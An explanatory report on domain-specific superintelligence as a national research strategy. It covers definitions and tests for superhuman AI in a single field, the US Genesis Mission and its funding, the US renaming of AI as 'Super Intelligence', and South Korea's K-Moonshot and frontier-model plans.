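# Domain-specific superintelligence as a national research strategy: the programmes, the case for specialising, and the doubts

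## What domain-specific superintelligence means

Domain-specific superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best human experts in one bounded field and need not be competent outside it. Several governments now fund AI systems that they hope will outperform scientists and engineers in fields such as fusion, materials, biology or electricity grid planning. Supporters think a specialised system can reach superhuman performance sooner than a general one. Opponents think general models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini will reach it first. Judging between them requires some agreement on what counts as superhuman performance. The terminology adds confusion, because the executive branch of the US government has called all AI "Super Intelligence" since September 2026.

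### Bostrom's distinction

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 described it as any mind, however built, whose thinking "greatly exceeds" that of people in nearly every field that matters. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), a chapter on using AI to augment human thinking, quotes this passage and adds that Bostrom also envisaged a "domain-specific" kind, which vastly surpasses people in particular cognitive domains and is useless outside them. The chapter's examples are Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, Google's program for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi.

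The full definition requires both breadth and a wide margin over human ability. The domain-specific form drops the breadth but keeps the margin, and people who use the phrase tend to forget the margin. A program that reads scans slightly better than a good radiologist is useful, but it isn't superintelligent, even in that domain. Deep Blue is a weaker example than its fame suggests. It won its six-game match against Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½, and that score alone doesn't show that it *greatly* exceeded him. Later chess programs did greatly exceed the best human players.

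Governments took notice of narrow systems when one produced results in biology that had more practical use than winning at chess. AlphaFold, built by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, a problem biologists had worked on for about fifty years. In 2020 it won the field's blind prediction contest by a wide margin, and for many proteins its predictions were nearly as accurate as laboratory measurements. DeepMind and its partners later published more than 200 million predicted structures for any researcher to use, and in 2024 two of AlphaFold's creators shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

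### Generalists, specialists and agents

Suppose a chemist wants a molecule that blocks a particular enzyme. She could ask a general-purpose model, which is trained on broad data and used for many kinds of task. She would describe what she wants in ordinary English, and the model would use whatever chemistry it had learned to suggest candidates and perhaps write code to screen them.

She could instead use a scientific foundation model, a large model trained on data from one or more sciences (structures, simulations, measurements) and adapted to many tasks in those fields. Given the enzyme's structure and a candidate molecule, such a model might estimate how tightly the two will bind. It could do this for a million candidates, but it couldn't process her request in English or assess whether the enzyme was worth blocking.

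Or she could hand the job to an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to results. The agent might call the binding model, discard the weak candidates, run a simulation on the rest and repeat the process. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes building whole systems this way. In this design, a small general model receives each question and splits it up. For a question about a new drug, it would send the legal part to a specialist model for law and the biochemical part to one for biochemistry, and the specialists would then reconcile their findings.

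When an agent finds a molecule using a general model to plan the search and a specialised binding model, it is hard to assign credit. Supporters of specialised systems will point to the binding model, and supporters of general ones to the model that planned the search. The fair test is to remove one component and measure how much worse the rest performs.

Fine-tuning also blurs the line between specialised and general systems. It means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Many "specialised" systems are therefore general models adapted to one field, and much of their ability comes from the earlier general training.

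All of these systems can produce wrong answers that sound confident, so much depends on the verifier, a procedure that checks answers automatically. Mathematics has the best verifiers. In a formal language such as Lean, a computer checks every step of a proof and rejects any that are wrong. Belova and colleagues also give the example of AlphaGeometry, which pairs a learned model with a symbolic engine for geometrical deduction and solves Olympiad-level problems. In physics or engineering the verifier may be a simulation, which is only as good as the equations and data behind it. In chemistry and biology it is often a laboratory measurement, which is slow and expensive.

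An autonomous laboratory is meant to speed up that last kind of check. AI chooses the experiments, robots run them, and the results guide the next choice. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Genesis Mission, the US programme to apply AI to scientific research, orders the Department of Energy to create a "closed-loop AI experimentation platform" along these lines.

### Three tests

"Far exceeds the best human experts within one bounded field" is easy to assert and awkward to check. A system should meet three conditions before anyone calls it superintelligent in a field:

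1. Its makers state the boundary of the field before the results come in.
2. Someone compares it with the best human experts in that field, directly or through a reliable intermediary, and it wins by a wide margin.
3. Its results hold up on cases that were not in its training data.

The domain's boundary has to be set before testing, because otherwise anyone can draw it afterwards around whatever the system does well. The system has to be compared with experts, because beating other AI models shows only which model is best, and all of them may be worse than a good specialist. The test has to use new cases, because a model trained on the answers, or on very similar ones, can score very well without being able to do the job.

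A pocket calculator passes these tests, since it is better at arithmetic than any living person and has no training data to leak. It would make little sense to build a national strategy around calculators, so the tests are only a minimum, and they don't measure how much a field is worth. A narrower field makes it easier for a system to qualify as superintelligent, but qualifying is then less informative for a government that wants cheaper fusion power. Most of the fields on ministries' lists are far wider than chess, and a system could be superhuman at one task within a field, such as predicting how a plasma will behave, but no help with the rest.

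AlphaZero qualifies as a domain-specific superintelligence, and its domain is three board games with fixed rules. DeepMind gave it those rules but no human games, and it learned by playing against itself, so a match against an outside opponent tested it on new material. In a thousand-game chess match against Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. The comparison with people is indirect, since its opponents in these matches were programs. But human champions had long had no realistic chance of beating those programs, so it is safe to infer that AlphaZero plays better than people do.

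AlphaFold very nearly qualifies as a domain-specific superintelligence. Its domain had a clear boundary, and the contest organisers tested it on proteins whose structures laboratories had measured but not yet published, which is about as clean a test on new cases as science offers. It also beat the other research groups that entered, which included many of the best people in the field. The doubt is that those people were experts in predicting protein structures, and a biologist who really needs to know a protein's shape can still measure it. If the measurement and the prediction disagree, biologists still accept the measurement.

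QwQ-Med-3, a medical model from Princeton University, does not qualify as a domain-specific superintelligence. In *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025) fine-tuned QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model, on 24,000 questions they generated from a knowledge graph (a database of facts stored as links between named things). They then tested the resulting model on ICD-Bench, their own set of multiple-choice questions covering 15 categories of disease, and it beat leading open and proprietary reasoning models in every category.

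Dedhia and colleagues define the domain adequately by naming the field and dividing it up, but their comparison is weaker. The headline result compares the model only with other models, so it doesn't show whether the model would outperform a physician. The test questions also resemble the training questions. They follow new paths through the same knowledge graph, which gives a model trained on that graph an advantage that might not carry over to a real ward. The model did improve on the one they started from when tested on outside sets of medical questions, which is decent evidence that the training taught it something it could use elsewhere. That result falls far short of showing that the model exceeds the best doctors, and they claim only in their abstract that it "takes a step towards medical superintelligence". A blind comparison with specialists, on cases whose outcomes became known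 later, would be much more persuasive.

### Who uses the phrase

Bostrom's distinction is more than a decade old, but the phrase's current technical use comes largely from papers like that one. Dedhia and colleagues describe superintelligence in terms of depth, meaning that a system outperforms the best human experts in a specialised domain. Their examples are proving open conjectures in number theory, developing new drugs for rare cancer subtypes, and finding magnetic semiconductors that work at room temperature. These tasks are much harder than a multiple-choice test, and they are a better standard for the phrase than the model it was introduced with.

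The 2026 paper by Belova and colleagues, which shares two authors with the earlier one, proposes domain-specific superintelligence as a programme for the whole industry. It also defends its use of "superintelligence", which AI companies generally reserve for something that comes after human-level general AI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes a technology executive, Guy Zidkia, who defines it as surpassing people across many disciplines "rather than within a single specialized field". By that definition, "domain-specific superintelligence" is a contradiction in terms. Belova and colleagues reply that they do mean superhuman, "but qualified by its adjective". This seems reasonable, since "world chess champion" is also understood to claim superiority only in chess.

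None of the main government programmes appears to have adopted the phrase "domain-specific superintelligence", though an official document somewhere may well contain it. The US government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* calls the Genesis Mission the nation's "flagship SI-for-Science initiative". *Korea has no plans to follow US push to replace term AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that South Korea has a "national AI foundation model project" and plans a separate project for frontier AI. Outsiders apply the phrase to programmes with other names, and no ministry has committed itself to meeting the standard it implies.

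### "Super Intelligence" with capital letters

The "SI" on the American website comes from Executive Order 14434, not from Bostrom. The order, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directs federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026), it covers official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents, but doesn't change existing statutes, regulations, contracts or grants.

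According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, Trump tried out the name at the UN General Assembly, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then held a poll on his social media account, in which "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The order followed within about a week of the speech. Its official justification is that today's leading systems do much more than imitate human intelligence. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, interprets the renaming as an effort to change how the public sees an unpopular technology.

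The order sets no threshold of ability for Super Intelligence (SI). It defines the term as whatever federal law already counts as artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". On a plain reading, that includes a spam filter. Every system that was AI on 28 September became SI two days later without any change in its capabilities. The Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025 as an effort to use artificial intelligence, is now an SI initiative and did not have to demonstrate anything to become one.

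A substantive definition may still come. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until about 28 November, to propose one for Congress. For now, the change is "linguistic" (Dickey, 2026, *AI by any other name?*).

Some people who like the new term dislike this use of it. In November, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, renamed its AI policy team after Super Intelligence. But *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* (Hammond, 2026) reserves the term for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several respects, and advises this and future administrations not to apply it to "any old algorithm". A modern chess program is therefore a domain-specific superintelligence by Bostrom's definition and is not Super Intelligence by Hammond's, but it is Super Intelligence under the order, for the same reason that the spam filter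 is.

Official terminology is inconsistent, even in Washington. Giella found that the Department of Energy announced new Genesis Mission awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence".

South Korea isn't adopting the term "SI" either. Its science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, used it before the National Assembly on 6 October while describing American efforts, which raised the question of whether Seoul meant to adopt it. An official at his ministry told Lee the same day that there had been "no consideration at our level of using such terminology". A Korean "AI" project and an American "SI" project may therefore be building the same kind of system, so comparing them requires looking at what each system can do.

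## The United States: the Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, which compared it to the Manhattan Project and put the Department of Energy in charge. The choice of department makes sense because it oversees 17 national laboratories, which have some of the world's fastest supercomputers and largest scientific instruments, and maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The Biden administration had proposed a similar programme called FASST, but it never got past planning, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* from the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

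The mission's best-known goal is to "double the productivity and impact" of American science and engineering within a decade. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) quotes this goal from the department's press release on the launch. The order itself contains no such number.

### What the order set up

*Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), the order behind the programme, requires the Energy Secretary to build the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system joining the laboratories' computers, data and instruments. The platform is to include supercomputers and secure cloud computing, AI agents, simulation and design software, scientific datasets, and equipment for automated experiments and manufacturing. It should also have "domain-specific foundation models across the range of scientific domains covered".

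Those models are the closest the order comes to domain-specific superintelligence, but they are still some way from it. Trump set no level of performance that they must reach relative to human experts or general-purpose models. The mission also isn't limited to specialised models, since the platform will run agents and several of the companies that joined make general-purpose models. IFP concludes from the department's plans that off-the-shelf language models won't be enough and that many of the projects will need purpose-built models. Even so, if the mission succeeds, supporters of specialised models and supporters of general-purpose models will both be able to claim some of the credit.

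The order gave the Secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 120 days to identify the first datasets and models, and 240 days to review which laboratories had robots that AI could direct. He had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge. An executive order cannot provide new money. The work is "subject to available appropriations", so either Congress funds it or agencies use their existing budgets.

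Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and a former head of IBM Research, directs the mission. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, coordinates the other agencies from the White House.

### From data to experiment and back

The basic idea is for data, models, agents and experiments to work in a loop. The Department of Energy's fact sheet *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* describes these as "closed loops that compress time to solution from years to months". One of the challenges, designing materials with chosen properties, shows how the loop should run.

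Suppose a laboratory wants a strong magnet that contains no rare-earth elements.

1. Staff collect measurements from past experiments, add results from supercomputer simulations, and put everything into one consistent format.
2. They train a scientific foundation model on this data to predict a material's properties from its composition and structure.
3. An agent uses the model to screen a very large number of candidates, then runs slower and more accurate simulations on the promising ones.
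4. Robots make the best few, and instruments measure them.
5. The measurements go back into the dataset, failures included, and the staff retrain the model before the next round.

The failures matter because scientists mostly publish their successes, so a model trained only on the literature sees few examples of what doesn't work.

The loop can run only as fast as its slowest step, and at present the first step is a problem. In an interview for *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* (Wilkinson, 2026), Gil said that "a huge amount of effort" was still needed to make existing datasets usable by AI. One challenge is to digitise eight decades of nuclear records, many of which exist only as written notes, printed pages and photographs. The fourth step may be harder to speed up. Robots can make and measure some materials in hours, but a test of how a reactor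 component ages under radiation can take years, and better predictions don't shorten it.

### The 26 challenges

The Department of Energy published its list in February 2026 as *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*. IFP sorts the 26 entries into eight on basic science, seven on cutting costs, six on national security, three on manufacturing, one on data centres and one on the old nuclear records. The challenges range from finding new quantum algorithms to speeding up safety paperwork at weapons facilities. In July, after more than 15 agencies had contributed, the list in the department's *Genesis Mission* grew to 33 entries. The additions include childhood cancer, drug discovery and the analysis of NASA's space data.

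Some entries have numerical targets. For nuclear power, the department wants to at least double the speed of reactor projects and cut operating costs by more than half. The electricity grid entry has some of the most specific figures. Many other entries, including fusion, have no numbers.

**Fusion.** The stated aim is to deliver fusion power sooner, but the entry gives no date, cost or amount of electricity, and no estimate of how long fusion would take without AI. The department wants an "AI-Fusion Digital Convergence Platform" built around digital twins, which are computer models that replicate a real machine or process. A fusion device needs a twin of the whole facility because its parts affect one another. A change in the plasma (the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion happens), for example, changes the heat and radiation that the walls must survive. Because detailed simulations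 of all this are slow, the platform would also use surrogate models, which learn from the simulations' output to give approximate answers quickly, perhaps quickly enough to help control the plasma in real time. The known laws of physics would constrain the models so that they don't predict impossible behaviour.

Part of this would be easy to check. In October the department chose Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, to lead work on a digital twin of SPARC, a fusion demonstration device. When SPARC runs, engineers can record the twin's predictions before each experiment and compare them with what the plasma does. The larger promise would be nearly impossible to check, because if a fusion plant opens in 2038, nobody will be able to say whether it would otherwise have opened in 2045.

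**The electricity grid.** The department aims for decisions 20 to 100 times faster and "at least 10% improvement in electricity cost and reliability". Neither target has a baseline. Grid decisions range from choosing which power stations to run in the next few minutes to approving a new wind farm's connection, which can take years. The entry doesn't specify which decisions should become faster, or what year they would be compared with. It is also unclear whether the 10% refers to household bills or wholesale prices. The goals of lower cost and higher reliability also conflict, since a utility can usually improve reliability by spending more on equipment.

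The models would use deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The department argues that utilities have the data but dislike risk, focus on their own regions and have little capacity to develop new technology, while the department has the computers and test sites.

Success on single decisions would be fairly easy to verify. Engineers could give the AI and the existing software the same planning problem, time both, and run a conventional calculation to see whether the AI's plan would overload any power lines. Utilities already record how long their customers go without power, so reliability is measurable too. An effect on cost would be harder to measure, because fuel prices, weather and new data centres also affect it. The best test would be to have some grid operators adopt the tools before others and compare the results,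 but the entry contains no such plan.

Reaching the grid target wouldn't show that a system was superintelligent in its field, because a tool could make routine decisions 100 times faster than an experienced planner without making better ones. Neither the fusion entry nor the grid entry includes a comparison with human experts.

### The money

Officials have announced Genesis money in large figures that partly overlap, and much of it is not new.

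In December 2025 the department awarded about $320 million to develop the platform. It then invited teams to apply for about $294 million to work on the challenges. IFP traces most of both sums to the department's regular annual budget, including research that its Office of Science was already paying for. Some new money came from the One Big Beautiful Bill, the 2025 tax and spending law, which gave the department $150 million for civilian AI-for-science work and $115 million for its nuclear weapons agency. Even if all of it had gone into the two rounds of funding, it would have covered less than half of their total.

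Funding commitments jumped in July 2026, when the White House announced more than $5 billion for the mission (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). The commitments came from more than 15 agencies and included datasets and research facilities as well as grants. Kratsios told a House committee that the money would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies (Kovac, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, 2026). This was mostly a decision about how agencies would use money and other resources, and Congress provided no new funding for it.

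*The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, gives a partial breakdown: more than $250 million from the Energy Department, over $200 million from the Defense Department for 2026 and over $1.3 billion for 2027, and an estimated $100 million or more from NASA over several years. These add up to a little under $2 billion, most of it for 2027, whose budget Congress had not yet passed.

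The department also announced its first 278 research projects that week, and their funding was probably not new money either. The largest award, $60 million over three years for AI and nuclear energy, was about a fifth of the total. The total was therefore about $300 million, roughly the size of the earlier call for proposals.

In October, Trump's administration announced a $6 billion science plan. IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026) lists quantum computing, nuclear-powered space exploration and biomedical research in the plan alongside Genesis. The biggest Genesis item was $2.4 billion in computing credits and AI tools from eleven companies, according to AIP's *The Week of Oct 12, 2026* (2026). There was also $100 million for a graduate fellowship. On the same day, the department awarded $159 million to 12 larger projects, including the SPARC twin.

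The White House requested $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office at the department in 2027, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. In November a Senate committee proposed up to $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three of the department's offices. Wilkinson reported on 23 November that Congress had not yet passed a 2027 budget for the department, and that a stopgap law was keeping its funding at 2026 levels until 11 December. The clearest example of new public money is still the $265 million from the 2025 law.

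### What the companies supply

More than two dozen companies had joined or expressed interest by December 2025, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Google. The White House's list included both groups, according to Invezz's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google, Microsoft among firms joining Trump's Genesis Mission* (2025). The department later set up the Genesis Mission Consortium, a formal group of partners, which opened to universities in July and grew from about 40 members that month to around 70 in November.

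Members are supposed to contribute computing power, technical expertise or AI tokens, the chunks of text by which companies meter use of their models. In return, they benefit from the department's data, scientists and facilities. In October, Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Google had earlier promised $40 million in tokens and cloud credits.

These pledges also overlap. Officials counted more than $800 million from consortium members in July and $2.4 billion from companies in October, but in November Wilkinson put the industry total at $2.5 billion, so the October figure probably includes most of July's. A dollar of credit is worth less to a laboratory than a dollar of grant money, because the laboratory can't use credit to pay a technician or repair an instrument. That credit probably costs the company less than a dollar to provide.

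Foreign governments are involved too. GovConWire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* mentions a $1 billion partnership between the department and Japan, announced in June.

### What had arrived by late 2026

The programme moved quickly for one with little new money. After a year the department had unveiled its platform, assembled the consortium and chosen 297 projects. The projects in the July round involved 16 of the 17 national laboratories, 142 universities and 157 companies.

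But these are all inputs to research, and scientific results are much harder to find. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), Gil says that the 12 winning teams "have already demonstrated what is possible". But the project descriptions cover what the teams will do, such as build the SPARC twin, make a database of RNA structures five times larger, and develop software to run particle accelerators. The lack of results is unsurprising, because most teams won their awards in July and few research projects produce a discovery in four months.

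The government may have better evidence internally. The order required the Energy Secretary to send Trump a report within a year, by 24 November 2026, covering "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies". It does not require the Secretary to publish the report.

### The case for the programme

Gil argues that AI is a new kind of scientific instrument. People used telescopes and microscopes to see things too far away or too small for the naked eye. He told Nuwer (2026), in *Darío Gil*, that AI and quantum supercomputers will "transform how we make sense of the very complex". On this view, a government should pay for them for the same reason it pays for particle accelerators. He also asks for patience, and told Wilkinson that Genesis is "a decade-long endeavor".

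*White House Orders AI for Science*, a newsletter article, quotes Kratsios calling the mission the "largest marshaling of federal scientific resources since the Apollo program". In July he claimed that the country could apply AI to discovery "at a scale no one else on the planet can match". The federal government has collected scientific data for decades, much of it on machines that no company owns. Some of it is classified, and a company training a general-purpose model on the public internet has never seen that part. These data are the best reason to think that the department could build something that AI companies wouldn't build anyway. Even IFP, which has plenty of complaints about the mission, thinks that generating datasets is one of the department's clear strengths.

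Genesis also belongs to a wider plan. In July, Kratsios published *Science: A New Golden Age*. The White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026) presents it as the first comprehensive rethinking of American science since Vannevar Bush's *Science: The Endless Frontier* in 1945. Kratsios argues that federal funding favours established institutions over individual scientists and that peer review tends to penalise bold ideas. He wants more support for startups and independent research groups, and proposes "golden tickets", which would let a single reviewer recommend an unconventional project that a panel might reject. Genesis fits awkwardly with his emphasis on individual scientists, because its larger awards go to teams that must combine a national laboratory, a company and a university or other nonprofit.

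### Objections to the design

IFP supports the mission but thinks it has far too many goals, noting that the Manhattan Project "had one goal, not 26". It says the department drew most of the challenges from work already under way at its laboratories, and that many lack a measurable outcome by which Congress could judge them. It also thinks that building a general platform for scientists and solving particular problems are different jobs, and that the department should decide which to do first.

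In its fact sheet, the department describes the challenges as "stress tests" for the platform, and trying AI in many places makes sense if the aim is to find out where it helps. Energy Secretary Chris Wright took the large number of good proposals as a reason to expand further, which has some merit because nobody knows which fields will benefit most. But the funding per project is small. Apart from the $60 million nuclear award, the other 277 projects in the July round averaged roughly $900,000 each, while IFP notes that some organisations put the cost of building AI into a new research area at hundreds of millions of dollars. The 12 October projects, averaging about $13 million each, are closer to a serious attempt. A stress test also needs a criterion for failure, and the fusion entry has none. Politics may explain the breadth better than science does. IFP acknowledges that cutting the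 list would hurt some laboratories more than others, and that members of Congress would fight for the ones in their states and districts.

Kratsios told the House committee in July that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. When lawmakers asked about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, he said he didn't know the details. The worry is that Genesis will grow at the expense of research unrelated to AI. IFP points out that some fields lack the data or instruments that AI needs, and that AlphaFold and the gene-editing tool CRISPR both benefited from small, early Energy Department grants.

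Gil has "pushed back" on reports that his office is diverting research money to Genesis, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). His denial is compatible with IFP's account of the early awards. If a laboratory's existing AI project has been renamed as part of Genesis, no other physicist has lost a grant, though no new money has arrived either. The $5 billion from other agencies is harder to defend, because agencies with fixed or falling budgets have to cut something else to provide it. Kratsios argues more broadly that moving money is an improvement because too few current grants aim at anything groundbreaking. He was defending a proposed rule that would let political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, choose which proposals to fund. Thousands of scientists have objected to the rule, and it makes his assurance that NSF awards will remain merit-based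 less comforting.

**Company access to public data.** Taxpayers paid for the datasets that will train these models, and the partners include some of the world's richest companies. IFP warns against "simply giving funds, data, or scientific expertise to industry" and wants federally funded scientists to get private resources and know-how in return. The order partly addresses this concern by requiring the Energy Secretary to set policies on who owns the mission's results and who may sell them, vet everyone who uses the platform, and impose common security rules on outside partners. But it leaves the terms of those policies to him and doesn't settle who owns a model that a company trains on federal data.

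AlphaFold shows that such an arrangement can work well. Google DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that began at one of the department's laboratories, and chose to share its predictions freely. The department could require such sharing. IFP suggests that one good reason to build a new model with public money would be to publish it for anyone to use.

**Unequal access to computing.** Researchers at small colleges may have good ideas but no means of training a model. Genesis could widen the gap between them and researchers at famous universities if it gives most of its computing power to large teams that include a national laboratory and a technology company. The mission's planners intend the opposite. The White House describes the platform as shared infrastructure and promises automated laboratories that scientists can run "from anywhere in the country". The Department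 of Energy also has existing programmes that give outside researchers time on its supercomputers. Whether any of this helps small colleges will depend on how officials ration access once demand exceeds supply. Company credits are a weak substitute for fair access to public machines, because they normally work only with the company that issues them and run out when its pledge does.

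## Programmes in South Korea, Europe and the rest of Asia

South Korea modelled its main AI-for-science programme, K-Moonshot, on the Genesis Mission. The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communication technology) announced it in February 2026 as a "Korean-style Genesis Mission". South Korea is also the clearest example of a government choosing between specialised and general systems, because it has separate projects for each and its officials have had to explain the difference. Britain, the European Union, Japan, China and Singapore have vaguer plans, and most avoid the choice by supporting computing and data that either kind of system can use.

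### K-Moonshot

The ministry wants to double South Korea's research productivity by 2030 and complete 12 "national missions" by 2035, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Launches Its Own 'Genesis Mission'... "Doubling Research Productivity by 2030"*. The US Department of Energy set the same productivity goal but gave itself a decade, while South Korea has about four years. In the newspaper's account, the announcement didn't explain how the ministry would measure productivity or from what baseline.

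Two of the missions concern health (new drugs and brain-machine interfaces) and three concern energy (nuclear power, fusion and solar cells). Two more are humanoid robots and "physical AI", which means AI that controls robots and other equipment. The others are space, materials, semiconductors, quantum technology and "AI scientists", agents that carry out research themselves. The last is unlike the rest because a working AI scientist would be a tool for the other eleven missions. Most of the missions are goals for a technology, not for an AI system. A much better solar cell, for example, would count as a success even if AI had given engineers only modest help.

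Each mission has one director, who is responsible for it and who picks the research tasks, plans them and sees the results through to commercial use. The ministry appointed the 12 directors on 27 May, about two months later than planned. Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Launches "K-Moonshot" Project with Official Ceremony* lists five professors, five people from public institutes and agencies, and two chief executives. The ministry wants a special law that would secure the directors' authority and let it pay them more than the normal rules allow.

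This is a sensible answer to one of the complaints about Genesis, where responsibility is spread over dozens of laboratories and hundreds of teams. A director can narrow a mission until someone can check it, and one mission has already narrowed from "nuclear power" on the February list to small modular reactors for ships in the director's job by May. But directors may serve part-time, which seems too little for someone running a national fusion effort. Another weakness is that the two chief executives, who run an AI company and a robotics company, now plan public research in or close to their own line of business.

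The government will build a shared platform for all 12 missions with data from 23 public research institutes. It is also buying graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, and will reserve about 8,000 of them for the missions. A ministry official expected K-Moonshot projects to cost about 500 billion won (roughly $370 million) in 2027, including projects that individual fields were already planning.

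### Specialised models for six fields

The part of South Korea's plans closest to domain-specific superintelligence is also one of the cheapest. In June 2026 the ministry started a programme to build specialised models in biology, materials and chemistry, earth science, nuclear fusion, nuclear power and rechargeable batteries. The programme will cost 22.5 billion won, about $17 million, from 2026 to 2029, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI to Power Bio, Nuclear Fusion, and Secondary Batteries*.

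One team has each field. Digital Today describes their tasks in more detail:

- **Biology.** The National Cancer Center will predict whether a drug's effect on cells in a dish will carry over to organoids (small lab-grown tissues that imitate organs) and then to animals.
- **Materials and chemistry.** Seoul National University will predict the properties of new polymers and electronic materials, and design materials to order.
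- **Earth science.** Pohang University of Science and Technology will build a climate and disaster model specifically for the Korean peninsula, covering heatwaves, floods and earthquakes.
- **Fusion.** Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST) will make a digital twin of the equipment that heats the plasma and drives electric current through it, and predict the plasma's state in real time.
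- **Nuclear power.** Another UNIST team will build agents that automate the safety assessment of power plants.
- **Batteries.** Yonsei University will combine data on materials, electrodes and whole cells to predict how a battery will perform and whether it is safe.

These are much better defined than "fusion" or "new drugs", and several have a natural verifier. Researchers can test the cancer model's predictions about drugs in mice, and can compare the fusion twin's forecasts with instrument readings a moment later. Comparing that twin with human experts would be rather pointless, since nobody can work out the state of a plasma in their head. But engineers already do the work of the nuclear safety project, so the ministry could give the agents and a team of experienced assessors the same reactor design with known faults, and count how many each side found. Neither Asia Business Daily nor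 Digital Today mentions such a test, or any level of performance that the six models must reach.

The average project gets 3.75 billion won over four years, or about $700,000 a year. That is enough for a good university group, and the ministry will also provide GPUs. But it seems unlikely to pay for the large new experimental datasets that the most ambitious versions of these projects would need, and officials don't claim it will. Kyungsook Yoon, who directs basic research policy at the ministry, expects the models and data to be a catalyst for K-Moonshot, and the ministry will release both on a public platform.

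### The frontier model

The government's proposed investment in one general-purpose model is about 200 times as large. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that the government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion). Of this, 3.9 trillion won would provide 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won would buy training data. Participating companies must match the public money with private funding.

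*정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026) reports that the ministry planned to invite applications as soon as the 2027 budget passed and to choose the recipients around February. Work would start in March 2027. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026) reports that the government's AI spending for 2027 stood at 9.4 trillion won after the National Assembly met on 2 December. The requested 4.7 trillion won would be half of that. Companies and academics responded that the state should also buy Korean AI, because models without customers won't build an industry.

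The immediate cause was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that appeared in preview in April 2026. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said officials and Korean companies concluded that competition had entered a different phase. South Korea already had a contest to build a national model, in which the state was lending GPUs to each team and eliminating the weakest teams. Ryu asked the contestants whether more GPUs would let them catch up. They told him the country would have to pool its resources instead of dividing them.

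In an interview in 안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*, Ryu calls it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies. He thinks the money could produce something close to China's best models, which would be good enough to solve a great many problems. So South Korea is seeking a strong model that no foreign company or government can take away, rather than betting that its own general model will be the first to exceed human scientists. Ryu describes such a model as a strategic and national security asset.

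The money would buy shares, so that the public gets some of the returns. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, told the National Assembly on 23 October that his ministry had first considered giving the job to the two winners of the existing contest. It switched to an open call, and from grants to equity, because giving more than 10,000 GPUs to chosen companies would have looked like favouritism. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, put the whole project at 16 trillion won, 5 trillion of it public and 11 trillion private, and argued that a company with that much capital could amount to a monopoly for a favoured group. He also worried that the government would press businesses to contribute. 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*, reports that Bae had not yet decided whether to set up a special company.

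### How officials divide the work

South Korea now has three layers of publicly funded models. The six scientific models are at the bottom, the national AI foundation model project is in the middle, and the frontier model is at the top. The foundation model project is a contest that began in 2025. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage are still competing, and the ministry will choose two finalists in February 2027. The contest originally aimed for about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, so the required performance rose as those models improved.

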